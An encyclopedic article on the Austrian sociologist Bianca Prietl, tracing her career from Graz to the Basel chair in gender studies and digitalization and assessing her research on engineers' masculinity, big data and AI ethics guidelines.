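# Bianca Prietl: a sociologist's path from engineers to big data, Graz to Basel

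## Training and academic posts, from Graz to Basel

Bianca Prietl is a sociologist, originally from Austria, who studies gender and technology. Since 1 January 2023 she has been Professor of Gender Studies with a focus on digitalization at the University of Basel in Switzerland. The chair covers how the gender order shapes the spread of technology through society and how that spread changes the gender order. In its announcement of the appointment, *New Professorship for Gender Studies* (2022), the university also spoke of using insights from feminist technology research to help people who develop digital technologies.

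Prietl's field is feminist science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology shape gender relations and how gender relations shape them. *Technik, Materialität/en, Geschlecht* (Paulitz, Prietl and Winter, 2022), a survey of the field's theories, says it developed from the 1980s onwards at the intersection of gender studies, the sociology of work and industry, and the wider social study of science and technology. Power is a constant theme in the field, so researchers ask how many women work with machines, but also who gains from the way a society divides technical work and why that division seems natural.

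### Graz, Aachen and Darmstadt

Prietl studied business administration and sociology at the University of Graz, specializing in gender studies and in science and technology studies. Prietl completed a doctorate in the social and economic sciences in 2017, with a thesis on engineers in renewable energy. The University of Basel also lists, without dates, research assistant posts in the sociology departments at Graz and at two German technical universities, RWTH Aachen and TU Darmstadt, as well as research stays in Norway and the United States.

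The addresses that authors put on their papers fill part of the gap. The earliest useful one is in *Variable and flexible constructions of gender within German engineering*, a conference-length paper by Tanja Paulitz, a sociologist of culture and knowledge, and Prietl. The paper is undated, but its material runs to 2009 and its newest reference is from 2010, so it probably dates from about then. Both gave the Department of Sociology at Graz as their address. The paper came out of a research project on gender in engineering that Paulitz directed there, funded by the Austrian National Science Fund. So Prietl was publishing on engineers with Paulitz roughly seven years before finishing the doctorate.

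Paulitz and Prietl may well have moved together from Graz to Aachen to Darmstadt, but author addresses establish only that both were at Graz. For Aachen, the Basel announcement documents only Prietl's time there. By 2022 Paulitz held a chair in sociology at Darmstadt, where Prietl had worked at some earlier point, and Prietl had moved on to Linz. An overlap at Darmstadt is therefore likely but not proven. The two did write together after Graz, producing a German handbook chapter on feminist theories of innovation in 2019, the theory survey with Martin Winter in 2022, and an English handbook chapter on innovation and design in 2025.

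The Graz paper also introduces the "symbolic level", an idea that Prietl kept using. Paulitz and Prietl used the term for the shared meanings that a culture attaches to things, such as "technology is male". They noted that earlier researchers had studied equal opportunities, what men and women do in technical workplaces, and how engineers see themselves, but had done much less work on the symbolic level. A head count can show that few women work in an engineering firm, but not why people regard one activity as engineering and another as mere help, or what picture of a man they associate with the word "engineer".

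To find those meanings, the two sociologists read more than 150 years of debate in the journal of the Association of German Engineers and treated it as a discourse. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used that word for the historically changing order of what people can think and say about a subject, which helps to produce the thing it describes. On this view, engineers who argue over whether their work is science or practice are also settling what kind of person counts as an engineer.

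### Linz: datafication and two surveys of the field

Prietl's next post was an assistant professorship on the social impact of digitalization at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria. She held it by 2021 and left for Basel at the end of 2022. The university's entry *Mitglied bei der Sektion Feministische Theorie und Geschlechterforschung, Österreichische Gesellschaft für Soziologie* lists her department as sociology with a focus on innovation and digitalization. It records her membership, in 2020 and 2021, of the Austrian Sociological Association's section for feminist theory and gender research.

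In author notes from her Linz years, Prietl described her current work as research on knowledge, power and technology in digitalization and "datafication". The 2026 chapter *Das Geschlecht der Datafizierung* defines datafication as an effort to capture social life as data, understand it through those data, and ultimately govern it. In *The Politics of Datafication*, Prietl again turns to Foucault, proposing to use his work to analyse digital data technologies. She also asks how such an analysis could address several relations of domination at once, gender being only one of them. The related Foucauldian term is power/knowledge, the idea that what counts as true and who holds power produce each other.

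The one open question about Prietl's qualifications also involves those two terms. According to the lecturer's biography on DH Bern's *Course 2*, a page about a lecture Prietl gave on digitalization and gender, TU Darmstadt awarded Prietl a habilitation in sociology for a thesis about power/knowledge and datafication. (A habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate, traditionally required for a professorship in German-speaking countries.) But the biography is labeled as written by an AI system, and neither Basel's announcement nor Prietl's staff page there mentions a habilitation. The claim is believable, since Prietl had worked at Darmstadt, the subject fits the author notes, and the degree may have come after the announcement, but it still needs confirmation from a university.

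Two surveys of feminist technology research from the Linz period best show how Prietl sees the field. Prietl wrote the first with Tanja Carstensen, a sociologist at the University of Hamburg, for *Digitalisierung (geschlechter-)gerecht gestalten* (2021), an issue of the Freiburger Zeitschrift für GeschlechterStudien on gender justice in digitalization. Carstensen and Prietl object to politicians and the press describing digitalization as a revolution that came from nowhere. They point out that its roots go back at least to the 1980s and that feminist researchers have been following it for about as long. The survey groups this research by subject into labour, technical objects, and politics on the internet.

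On labour, Carstensen and Prietl build on the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn's finding in the 1980s that men designed, sold and repaired the new machines while women operated them. They trace this division to the old tie between technology and masculinity and, following Cockburn, explain that the tie has lasted because its content can change. Technical skill meant muscle and a feel for the machine in the factory, and mathematics and analysis in the engineering office, but people saw both as masculine.

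The sociologist Judy Wajcman extended the argument by calling the modern concept of technology androcentric, meaning that it treats men, or what a culture counts as masculine, as the unspoken norm for everyone. Big, loud, dirty machines and expensive cutting-edge devices count as technology, but household appliances hardly do, so a woman who uses them every day gets no credit for technical competence.

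Whole occupations have shifted between men and women along this line. Secretaries had been well-regarded men, until the typewriter arrived and the job lost standing and became women's work. Women did most of the programming in the pioneering years, and men took over as its prestige rose. Carstensen and Prietl conclude that digital technology has not broken the pattern, although some researchers had hoped it would because it is clean, quiet and light and has more to do with communication than with strength. Their examples go beyond gender. Mostly young, well-educated and well-off men develop digital technology in the centres of the industry, while badly paid workers in the Philippines delete violent and pornographic material from the internet. Platforms for booking cleaners have automated the organizing that middle managers used to do, but mostly women still do the cleaning.

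The survey's example for technical objects is Jeanette Hofmann's 1997 study of word processors. The designers of one program had pictured a female typist with no technical sense and no ability to learn, so they fixed every step in advance and left her almost no freedom. Another program, sold for professional typists who were willing to learn, gave its users far more independence and let them work faster. The first design then produced the sort of user its designers had assumed. Researchers call this co-construction, meaning that gender and technology shape each other and neither comes first.

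The record on internet politics is more hopeful. Campaigns such as #metoo drew wide public attention to subjects like sexism and violence against women, but many people overlooked at first that the Black activist Tarana Burke had coined the phrase in 2006, and access to digital technology remains very unequal. Carstensen and Prietl find that new technologies have seldom dismantled relations of domination, though they do open room for renegotiation where they disrupt the established arrangement of work, technology and gender. They also criticise their own field for losing sight of the link between work and technology. Since the 1990s, they argue, technology researchers have concentrated on objects, while gender researchers who study work have largely stopped analysing technology.

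Paulitz and colleagues cover some of the same ground in the 2022 survey but sort it by theory. They describe three "thought styles", a term they borrow from Ludwik Fleck, who in 1935 described science as a set of shared, learned habits of seeing. A thought style determines what researchers can take as an object of study.

The society-critical style, strongest in the 1980s, dealt with structures: who gets which job, who earns what, and how computers in offices and factories change the division of labour between the sexes. "Material" here meant money and positions. The constructivist style of the 1990s and early 2000s shifted attention to how people make gender and technology through practice and shared meanings, and from skilled trades to engineers and designers. This approach can explain why unusually many women study computer science in Malaysia, which could not happen if the computer itself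 made computing masculine. Vivian Lagesen found that people there regarded hands-on work with electronics and mechanical objects as masculine, but programming as theoretical and therefore suitable for women.

New materialism, the most recent style, follows Karen Barad, a theorist who draws on quantum physics. Barad criticizes the constructivists for still treating gender and technology as separate things that act on each other. Barad argues that such things exist only within their relations, in which matter plays an active part. Politically, this shifts the emphasis towards researchers' and designers' responsibility for what they help bring about.

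Paulitz and colleagues see this as a series of shifts, each with gains and losses, rather than a story of progress. The focus has generally moved from structures of unequal distribution to particular objects, professions and practices. The three sociologists observe that constructivists and new materialists both stress the importance of society at large and of global relations, but usually do not analyse them systematically. New materialists also tend to lose sight of technology itself, because they treat everything as a process of matter taking shape.

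Researchers in the field wrote both surveys and cite their own work in them. Paulitz and colleagues acknowledge that they belong to the community they describe, and that selecting much-read works makes those works look central once more. The Graz research on engineers is clearly constructivist in style, with its interest in knowledge and symbols, so the criticism that this style neglects structures also applies to Prietl's starting point.

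### The Basel chair

The University of Basel created a new professorship for the post, citing years of rising student numbers in gender studies and the faculty's wish to build up digitalization as a subject across disciplines. Marion Schulze and Alain Müller already shared an assistant professorship there in gender research and cultural anthropology, and Prietl's post added a chair with a sociological focus.

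She heads a research group on gender studies and digitalization. According to the AI-written Bern biography, she also co-chairs Basel's Centre for Gender Studies. The University of Basel's *Prof. Dr. Marion Schulze* supports this but doesn't prove it. It lists Schulze as "Co-Chair", so there must be at least one other. Prietl and Schulze also moderated a discussion about the future of gender studies in Basel in May 2026, which Gender Campus announced in *ROUNDTABLE «Past, Present, and Futures of Gender Studies»*.

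Prietl sits on the seven-member board of Basel's research network Responsible Digital Society, whose members study the social, ethical, legal, economic, psychological and political consequences of the digital transformation. The network also promotes exchange about artificial intelligence and data-driven research. Her colleagues on the board come from law, economics, clinical research, computer science and the digital humanities. According to the network's *RDS Board Elections*, its professors and senior staff re-elected the whole board, unopposed, until the summer of 2027. Having a gender scholar help run the network alongside computer scientists is close to what the university had in mind when it set up the chair.

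Paulitz is Prietl's longest-standing co-author. The others worked with her on data research, and most appear in the group's publication list, the University of Basel's *Geschlechterforschung (Prietl)*. Daniel Houben edited the book *Datengesellschaft* with Prietl in 2018, and in 2023 they published an article on digital technologies and gender inequality. Stefanie Raible co-wrote two studies with Prietl on how data science became an academic discipline, published in 2023 and 2024. Jutta Weber and Prietl wrote a 2026 textbook chapter on knowledge, power and technology, using artificial intelligence as their example. Their collaboration dates back to Prietl's time in Linz, since Carstensen and Prietl were already citing a forthcoming text by Weber and Prietl in 2021.

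Doris Leibetseder is a postdoctoral researcher at Prietl's chair in Basel. Leibetseder received a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna in 2008 and later held a European research fellowship at Uppsala to study queer and transgender people's access to assisted reproduction, according to the University of Basel's *Dr. Doris Leibetseder*. In 2025 Leibetseder and Prietl published a chapter on kinship and on how reproductive technologies assign value to lives, a subject not closely related to engineers or data science.

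## Studies of engineers and masculinity

Prietl studied engineers for most of the 2010s, first with Paulitz and then alone in her doctoral thesis. Their Austrian Science Fund project (grant P 22034-G17) ran from 2010 to 2013. They read the engineers' journal and interviewed engineering academics. Both women gave RWTH Aachen as their address on a 2013 paper and TU Darmstadt on one from 2016, so they were colleagues at both universities as well as at Graz.

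### Theorists and generalists

In *Spielarten von Männlichkeit in den „Weltbildern“ technikwissenschaftlicher Fachgebiete* (2013), Paulitz and Prietl report on 19 interviews at Austrian technical universities, four of them with women. Most interviewees came from mechanical, electrical or civil engineering. Some worked in basic fields, such as mechanics or the theory of electrical engineering, and others in applied ones, such as vehicle construction or electric drives. The interviewers asked about careers, daily work and the ideal engineer. They brought up gender only late, so that interviewees could decide whether it mattered.

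The interviewees agreed on many points. Nearly all said that they were very interested in technology and that engineers shape the world. One professor told the interviewer that sociology merely explains it. The interviewees treated their subject as gender-neutral and attributed the shortage of women to causes outside it, although the women also called the field a male domain. The only widespread stereotype was that women care less about technology, which one civil engineer used to argue against quotas.

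The image of the engineer also varied with the field. In the conference paper *Epistemic cultures of engineering*, Prietl and Paulitz (2014) call the two main versions the "engineering theorist" and the "engineering generalist", and trace them to an old split between theory and practice in German engineering.

The theorist dominates in fields where people do basic research or work mainly with computer models. Theorists said that curiosity drove them, that they had always wanted to know how things work in principle, and that nobody gets far without mathematics. One insisted that hard work could not replace talent.

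The generalist dominates in applied fields close to industry. Generalists valued experience and a "feel" for what is feasible, and mathematics was only one requirement among many. One generalist remembered building dams at weekends as a child. They described themselves as research managers who raise money, lead teams and deal with industrial partners. They joked that the job called for an "egg-laying wool-milk-sow", a German expression for an animal that can do everything.

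Paulitz and Prietl argue that both images of the engineer, the theorist and the generalist, are implicitly masculine. An electrical engineering professor called interest the most important thing in a student, and later said it was probably no accident that women had less interest in technical jobs. He thus denied women as a group the quality that defines the theorist. Generalists pride themselves on reconciling competing demands, yet a civil engineering professor said that a fourteen-hour day was incompatible with the life of a 30-year-old woman who was planning a family.

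The case for the theorist is stronger, because the professor used the same criterion both times. Combining research with fundraising is rather different from combining a job with children, and Paulitz and Prietl only raise the link between them as a question. They also leave open whether interviewees thought of talent as male.

Women also contributed to both portraits. A woman in mechanical engineering supplied much of the description of the theorist's curiosity and long days at the computer, and a woman professor spoke of the "feel" for feasibility. Paulitz and Prietl were studying a shared image rather than differences between men and women, so this doesn't refute their argument. "Masculine" here describes the image, whether a man or a woman holds it.

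### The engineer as manager

The research manager appears again in the part of the project on the journal of the Association of German Engineers. For *Technikwissenschaftliche Business Masculinity als aufstrebender Ingenieurdiskurs* (2016), Paulitz and Prietl read 47 articles from the journal, dating from 1980 to 2009.

From the 1980s, contributors argued that engineers needed more than technical knowledge. In 1989 Franz Josef Heeg, a specialist in work organization at RWTH Aachen, drew up a long list that included communication, creativity, assertiveness and knowledge of markets, but he mentioned technical knowledge only in a brief parenthesis. Paulitz and Prietl take that brevity as a sign of technical knowledge's high standing. In their view, it was so obviously the core of the job that it needed no explanation, whereas Heeg had to justify the new skills as additions. By 2006 a contributor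 was warning that engineers without such breadth could become *Fachidioten*, people who know nothing but their own subject.

Paulitz and Prietl found the limits of this ideal, which hardly mentions gender and looks open to anyone, in articles about the shortage of engineers. Contributors proposed filling the gap with women, older engineers and migrants. A 1988 article said that firms could and must consider women, partly because new production systems demanded less physical strength. It also said that people usually become less willing to deal with new technology as they age. In 2002 the association's president called for quick decisions on immigration for highly qualified workers. Paulitz and Prietl reason that if these groups are reserves, the normal recruits, whom nobody needs to mention, are young German men.

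Paulitz and Prietl connect engineers who present themselves as managers with "hegemonic masculinity". The sociologist Raewyn Connell uses this term for the dominant idea of manhood in a particular time and place, which justifies men's power over women and ranks some men above others. Connell and Wood saw a current version of it in the international businessman. Paulitz and Prietl argue that these engineers gain some of the businessman's prestige, and that this helps them as universities increasingly operate like companies.

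The evidence for this is uneven. Only two of the 47 articles are mainly about women, and the point about migrants rests largely on one short item. The journal also had a woman as editor-in-chief and printed some portraits of women engineers that didn't draw attention to their gender, so Paulitz and Prietl concede that the engineer had become a contested or at least ambiguous figure.

In a 2009 portrait of a "resolute" woman who ran a technical firm, the anonymous writer credited her with business skill and the firm's late founder with technical genius. This raises a further difficulty, because management is the woman's part here and invention the man's, but elsewhere in the analysis management links the engineer to a dominant masculinity. Paulitz and Prietl answer that the profession can draw on either figure, the inventor or the manager, as the occasion requires. That fits Cockburn's account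 of the tie between technology and masculinity, but it also makes the argument hard to refute, since almost any flattering description of an engineer could count as masculine.

Paulitz and Prietl acknowledge that a study of a professional journal cannot establish what engineers do in companies or how the public sees them.

### Renewable energy and the doctoral thesis

For the thesis, Prietl moved from studying universities to studying industry. A summary by Prietl gives its original title as *Vergeschlechtlichte Praktiken der Grenziehung zwischen ‚Technik‘ und ‚Sozialem‘* ("gendered practices of drawing boundaries between 'technology' and the 'social'"). The University Council at Graz supported the work with a €24,000 grant for young researchers, and Prietl passed with distinction in March 2017. Westfälisches Dampfboot published the book in 2018 as *Energiewende = Geschlechterwende?* ("energy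 transition = gender transition?").

People associate renewable energy with nature and sustainability, and equality campaigners had promoted it as a field that would appeal to women. However, a 2005 survey had found about as few women there as in conventional energy and water supply. Prietl asked whether, at the symbolic level, the idea of what an engineer is had changed along with the technology.

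Prietl interviewed 16 engineers in leading positions, four of them women, at six medium-sized firms in Germany and Austria. *Ingenieurinnen, die es geschafft haben!?* (2018), an article about the four women, explains that Prietl chose managers because they have absorbed the norms of their profession and act as gatekeepers who influence other people's careers. Prietl picked firms and interviewees to cover different energy sources and kinds of engineering work, and had trouble finding any women. As in the Austrian study, questions about gender came near the end of the interviews.

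Prietl found that technology was still largely associated with the male and nature with the female, even in a field whose supposed closeness to nature was meant to attract women. There was no single image of the engineer, but the different versions had a lot in common. Interviewees kept a traditional idea of engineering, reduced technology to machines and treated nature as something to use.

Prietl's 2017 article *Technology Change = Gender Change?*, in the journal *Engineering Studies*, describes how interviewees contrasted their own "professional" engineering with an "alternative" kind. They presented professional work as hard, sincere, structured and reliable. They looked down on the alternative kind and associated it with femininity, so Prietl infers that the professional kind was implicitly masculine.

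This contrast was useful to the engineers because renewable energy was still a fairly new field and they were competing for recognition. Prietl therefore calls masculinity a "symbolic resource" that engineers can use to present themselves as managers or professionals and so improve their position. In her account, engineers can convey masculinity by stressing hard, reliable work, without boasting about being men.

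Sixteen managers are too few to represent a whole industry, and research among installers and households gives a more mixed picture. *'A Heat Pump Needs a Bit of Care'*, an ethnographic study of heat pumps and solar power in people's homes, found both stable and fragile relations between gender and technology.

### Women who called their field fair

All four women in the thesis sample had reached senior positions. They repeatedly said their gender had not held them back, but they also told stories suggesting that it had.

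Julia Jung (Prietl changed all the names) managed electrical maintenance throughout Germany for a biomass power plant operator. Asked whether her gender played a role at work, Jung said no, then immediately described her visits to other firms. She would arrive with a foreman, and someone would ask him whether he had brought his "intern". He would reply that she was his boss, everyone at the table would swallow, and the meeting would continue. On the telephone, people asked her to put them through to someone technical, but after three or four sentences they realized that she knew what she was talking about.

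In the first story, the hosts did not greet Jung but talked about her to the man beside her. Prietl thinks this suggests that they found it surprising, if not unthinkable, for a woman to be a man's superior in a technical field, and that the swallowing was a bodily reaction to learning they were wrong. The foreman's word was enough to correct the mistake, but on the telephone Jung had to prove her competence herself. Her engineering degree was evidently not enough. Prietl calls women in this situation "precarious subjects", because other people can withdraw their recognition of them as engineers at any time.

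One possible explanation for why the women still described the field as fair comes from the sociologist Angelika Wetterer, who argues that people have learned to talk about equality while still practising inequality. Prietl objects that the contradiction here lies within the talk, since the women spoke of both equality and inequality. Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic violence" comes closer to explaining this. He argues that people in a weaker position see the world through the categories of the dominant group, and so come to accept their disadvantages as normal.

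Prietl finds Foucault more useful still. On this reading, unwritten rules about what people can say in a technical field make discrimination hard to mention, except as an exception or in confidence. The best evidence comes from Hannah Hahn, a process engineer at Jung's company. She said she had offered to lead a large project, the firm had found someone else, and her head of department had told her not to get pregnant halfway through. Then she added "between us" and laughed. Earlier in the interview, she had said her experiences were really all positive.

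Jung's answer may take less theory to explain. The intern story took place at other firms, and Jung may have thought it too minor to count against her own workplace. Hahn's "between us" is harder to dismiss, and none of the men reported comparable treatment. But three of the four women worked for the same company, so their accounts cannot show how common such experiences are.

In 2016, Prietl wrote separately about fathers working in renewable energy. The assumption that women do the caring has different consequences for these men and leads to an ambivalent image of masculinity.

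### Finding gender in neutral statements

Most people in these studies said gender had nothing to do with engineering. A sceptic could object that Paulitz and Prietl found masculinity because they were looking for it, since an interpreter who expects it can read it into any neutral remark.

Paulitz, the Graz sociologist Susanne Kink, and Prietl address this problem in *Analytical Strategy for Dealing with Neutrality Claims and Implicit Masculinity Constructions* (2016). They argue against assuming that technology is masculine and interpreting every statement accordingly, because researchers who do that introduce the gender difference they are supposed to be investigating. Their data are 48 interviews, 14 of them with women, from the Science Fund project and a companion project on the natural sciences. They had already used the same approach in *Fachliche Distinktion und Geschlechterunterscheidung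 in Technik- und Naturwissenschaften* (2015) to compare basic and applied fields.

The researchers introduced themselves to interviewees as sociologists interested in professional practice. They asked about women's emancipation late in the interview, alongside globalization, migration and new communication technologies. They analyzed each interview separately, comparing what the person said about the profession with what the same person said about women. If the same criterion appeared in both, they inferred that an androcentric norm lay behind the apparently neutral description of the profession.

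One of their two worked examples is the electrical engineering professor who prized interest and thought women had less of it, so the 2013 and 2016 papers share some evidence. The other is a chemistry professor who said that research took "100 percent engagement", that there were no part-time findings, and that young researchers should preferably go abroad. In a much later passage, he said that hardly any women became professors in his area because they were reluctant to go abroad and often put a partner's career first when they started a family.

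This is a safeguard because both halves of the comparison come from the interviewee and readers can check the quotations. But it answers only part of the objection. The researchers themselves raised the subject of women, and they report that many interviewees responded with stock phrases from public debate. The chemist may also have been describing what he had seen happen to women colleagues, rather than picturing a good chemist as a man.

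The method's high success rate is also a problem. Paulitz and colleagues report matching patterns in almost every interview, which could mean either that the gender norm is nearly universal or that the test is too easy to pass. They offer no comparison that would help to decide, such as how often an interviewee uses the same criterion for two unrelated topics.

Even a flawless interpretation would not show how a professor or manager chooses between candidates. Paulitz and Prietl said in 2013 that they were not investigating why women are scarce in engineering. Prietl went further in 2018 and argued that the masculine image of the engineer shapes women's chances of taking part in the profession. That is plausible, since people who hold this image often make decisions about other people's careers, and Hahn described one such decision. But the article gives only Hahn's side, without the department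 head's reasons or the qualifications of the person who got the job. To show an effect on hiring or promotion, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similarly qualified men and women or observe selection decisions.

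## The move to big data and the critique of algorithmic decisions

Prietl's first book about data, *Datengesellschaft* ("data society"), edited with Houben, came out in 2018, the same year as the thesis on engineers. It has twelve chapters by other researchers, on subjects such as self-tracking, online reviews, cloud computing and the algorithmic control of low-skilled work. The editors wrote the introduction and a closing chapter of about sixty pages. No chapter title mentions gender or engineers. Prietl's feminist work on data followed a year later.

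In the 2026 chapter on datafication, Prietl cites the introduction to *Datengesellschaft* for the idea that people make data rather than find them. Somebody decides what counts as relevant and what to record. Prietl later used the example of Amazon's records of job applicants, which distinguished only women and men, so non-binary people did not appear in them.

*Refuting the myth of neutral technology* (2023), an essay Prietl wrote for the University of Basel's magazine on taking up the chair, sets out her critique of artificial intelligence but doesn't mention engineers or how she came to the subject. Any link between her work on engineers and her work on data is therefore an inference from the publications. The best evidence for one is that in both she questions claims of neutrality. Paulitz and Prietl looked for the norm behind the engineers' claim that their profession was gender-neutral,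 and Prietl does the same with the claim by advocates of big data that their results are objective.

### Three assumptions

"Big data" means very large, varied and fast-growing data sets, and the hopes that people attach to analysing them. Prietl was mainly interested in the hopes. She set out her argument in a short English conference paper, *Big Data: Inequality by Design?* (2019), and in a longer German article, *Die Versprechen von Big Data im Spiegel feministischer Rationalitätskritik* (2019). A third paper that year, in the journal *Feministische Studien*, dealt with algorithmic decision systems, software that scores or sorts people to make or prepare decisions about them.

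For the first two papers, Prietl collected advocates' promises about big data and critics' objections to it, and grouped them under three assumptions about knowledge. She did not examine any software. Following Foucault, she treated big data as a "regime of truth", a set of rules about who can produce knowledge that others accept as true, and by what methods.

Prietl calls the first assumption "data fundamentalism", a term she takes from the researcher Kate Crawford. It is the belief that data can capture life and that knowledge is objective when no person has influenced it. Her example comes from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who wrote a bestseller on big data. They say that analysts used to test a few hypotheses chosen in advance, but can now "let the data speak" and find connections nobody had thought of.

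Prietl replies that this ideal has a history. In the eighteenth century people expected a scientist to have good judgment, and gentlemen of high rank vouched for experiments with their names. In the nineteenth century scientists came to see their own judgment as a source of error and the machine as a model of discipline. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this "mechanical objectivity". Feminist theorists add that the impersonal, rational knower was imagined as a Western man, in contrast to women and people of colour, whom scientists regarded as tied to their bodies and feelings.

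Prietl's present-day example comes from Renyi Hong's study of personnel management. Hong found that big data put women at a disadvantage in two ways. People associate computing and analysis with men, which counts against the women who work in personnel departments. The demand for numbers also hides emotional work, which women mostly do and which is hard to count.

Under the second assumption, called "post-explanatory anticipatory pragmatics", analysts stop asking why something happens and instead predict what will happen next and act on the prediction now. Prietl's example is a 2008 article by Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, who asked, "Who knows why people do what they do?" Anderson thought it was enough that they do it and that we can measure it.

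Prietl describes regression analysis as the usual method. It estimates how variables have moved together in past data and uses the pattern to forecast. She illustrates the danger with a 2015 experiment by Datta and colleagues, in which Google showed advertisements for management jobs more often to profiles marked as male. If the software had found that few managers are women and chosen its audience accordingly, fewer women would see the advertisements, fewer would apply, and the next round of data would confirm the pattern. Prietl admits that this mechanism is an assumption, because Google's algorithm is secret.

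The German article discusses a more serious case, the risk scores that American authorities use when considering prisoners for early release. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that these scores were systematically higher for Black people than for white people, although race was not a variable. Prietl explains that the software relies on factors correlated with past offending, such as leaving school early, being unemployed or having relatives with a criminal record. In an unequal society, these factors are more common among Black Americans, so individuals get worse scores because of conditions they did not create.

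She also gives three reasons why such results are hard to challenge. People would need other data, or expert knowledge of how the existing data was produced. They often get no reason for the decision. And they may not find anyone to complain to, because a machine appears to have made it.

Prietl, citing Geoffrey Bowker, allows that an analyst who looks for patterns without first sorting people by sex or class might find some that contradict stereotypes. But this advantage disappears if the analyst takes every pattern as the truth without asking where it came from.

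The third assumption, "anti-political solutionism", is the belief that engineers can break any problem, including social ones, into small pieces and fix each with technology. Prietl quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 promise that Facebook would build the "social infrastructure" for a global community that works for everyone. She traces the attitude to the "Californian ideology", a mixture of hippie counterculture and free-market economics that two British critics described in the 1990s. Its followers distrust bureaucracy and party politics, and expect networks and equal access to information to let talented people rise.

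Prietl objects that access is far from equal and that a belief in merit tends to stabilize inequality, because it ignores that people start from different positions. She suggests that the industry's leaders overlook this because they are mostly white, well educated and well off, and so mistake their own view of the world for everyone's.

### Neither random nor accidental

Prietl concludes from these assumptions that algorithmic discrimination is "neither random nor accidental". Records of an unequal society contain unequal outcomes. Analysts who care more about prediction than explanation reproduce those outcomes, and if they also think that data simply reflect reality, they have no reason to question the result. Colleagues who distrust politics and rarely face discrimination themselves are unlikely to notice the harm. The harm therefore falls mostly on people who were already disadvantaged,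 whereas random errors would affect everyone.

Part of this argument is convincing. A program that accurately predicts outcomes from an unequal record will predict unequal outcomes, even if its developers mean well and its code has no errors. But the three assumptions explain less than Prietl suggests. A developer who rejected all three and trained a program on the same hiring records would get much the same program. The beliefs matter more afterwards, when people decide whether to check the program, correct it or use it at all.

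People can also respond to the same prediction in different ways. An employment office that expects a mother to have trouble finding work can give her less support or more.

Prietl takes the assumptions from prominent advocates and her examples of discrimination from systems that other people made, but she doesn't show that the makers shared the advocates' beliefs. She also defines her subject loosely. In the German article, she says she doesn't separate "real" big data analysis from conventional analysis of large data sets, so a prison risk score and Google's advertising system count as the same thing.

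Prietl acknowledges the first of these problems, warning that promises are not the same as practice and leaving it to later research to find out how the assumptions work in use. The German conclusion is also milder than the English slogan and easier to defend. There, Prietl describes discrimination as "rather" (*eher*) the systematic result of a failure to reflect on power than a matter of chance errors.

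### An analysis of power without a centre

In *The Politics of Datafication*, a paper for a German Sociological Association session on algorithms and intersectionality, Prietl outlined what the missing research might look like. Intersectionality is the idea that gender always works together with other divisions such as class, age and ethnicity. None is more important by definition, so researchers have to find out in each case which ones matter and whether they strengthen or weaken one another.

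Prietl starts from Foucault's view that power exists in relations between people, not as a possession, and that it produces things, including the kinds of person a society recognizes. On this view, large structures of domination, such as men's over women, result from many local relations that have become stable.

Foucault had little interest in what distinguishes a machine from a statement, so Prietl also draws on Donna Haraway and other theorists of technology, who see people and devices as shaping each other. Neither Foucault nor Haraway says enough about the social position of the people involved. To address this, Prietl borrows from Paulitz, who in 2012 had combined Foucault with Bourdieu's concept of a field, an arena in which people with unequal resources compete for position. This borrowing is the most concrete link between the research on engineers and the research on data.

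The proposal ends in three groups of questions for empirical work:

- Who can know what by means of a digital data technology, whose claims do others accept, and what becomes impossible to know?
- What do people actually do when they develop and use it, and which cultural ideas do they draw on?
- Where do these people stand in fields divided by gender, class and other inequalities, and which relations of power does their work put into effect?

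Prietl wants researchers to begin with local practice. She rejects the popular comparison with the panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate, and the habit of treating China's social credit system as the typical case. Both put a single ruler at the centre. Prietl expects domination to be more scattered, and thinks data technologies can create new forms of it, continue old ones, or even reduce some.

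This is more open than the argument about big data, which almost always concludes that inequality is reproduced. It is also only a plan, as Prietl says. A researcher who followed it would have to spend time with the developers of a hiring program and the personnel staff who use it, but Prietl's next study of the subject was again about texts.

### Sixteen ethics guidelines

By 2020 companies, governments and professional bodies were answering criticism of AI with ethics guidelines. The German watchdog AlgorithmWatch had an inventory of 160 that summer, most published since 2018. Prietl selected 16 of these guidelines for *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* ("why ethics standards aren't everything", 2021). She presented the work in English the same year at a conference in Graz.

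She chose the 16 texts by theoretical sampling, selecting cases for their differences in order to develop an idea, rather than at random to represent the whole. The texts were published by business, government, academia or civil society, and their reach is national, international or global. They range from recommendations and voluntary commitments to binding agreements.

Other critics had already attacked the influence of industry. Facebook had helped pay for an institute for AI ethics in Munich, and company representatives had played a leading part in drafting the European Commission's guidelines. Prietl shares the suspicion that such ethics is partly a way of avoiding regulation, but she asks instead what the guidelines allow people to criticize and what they leave out.

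Prietl finds three weaknesses in the guidelines. They address an independent, rational individual, typically a developer who needs to follow the right rules, and hardly cover the circumstances in which that person works. They treat bias as an isolated fault in a machine or a person that experts should fix with a specific, preferably technical remedy. They also make fairness the goal without accounting for people's unequal positions.

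She develops the last point in the 2026 chapter. The guidelines cover transparency, security, reliability and trust at length, but the words inequality, power and domination hardly occur in them. A few list reducing inequality as an aim, but they seldom explain what that would involve, and where they do, they equate it with fairness, meaning the same treatment for everyone. Prietl objects that equal treatment is not enough for people who start from unequal positions. The guidelines also give far more space to how to design a technology well than to whether anyone should use it.

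Prietl identifies these weaknesses mainly from what the texts leave out. This is a reasonable way to study a discourse, but it depends on what the reader expects to find, and the chapter uses "seldom" and "hardly ever" without giving counts. The sixteen documents are a tenth of the inventory, and Prietl doesn't claim to describe AI ethics as a whole. She names the 2018 report of New York University's AI Now Institute as one of the few that deal with the economics and ownership of data.

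The sample also reflects the period in which it was collected. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

### Can better data repair bias?

An engineer might respond that bias is a technical problem with technical solutions, such as collecting more data when a data set leaves people out or adjusting the program when its results are unfair.

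One of Prietl's examples supports the engineer. Image databases overrepresent people from the global North, so a program for detecting skin cancer was more accurate on lighter skin. Prietl wants critics to look at the historical inequality behind such databases. That would explain why pictures of darker skin are missing, but patients with dark skin would still benefit from a program trained on a more representative set.

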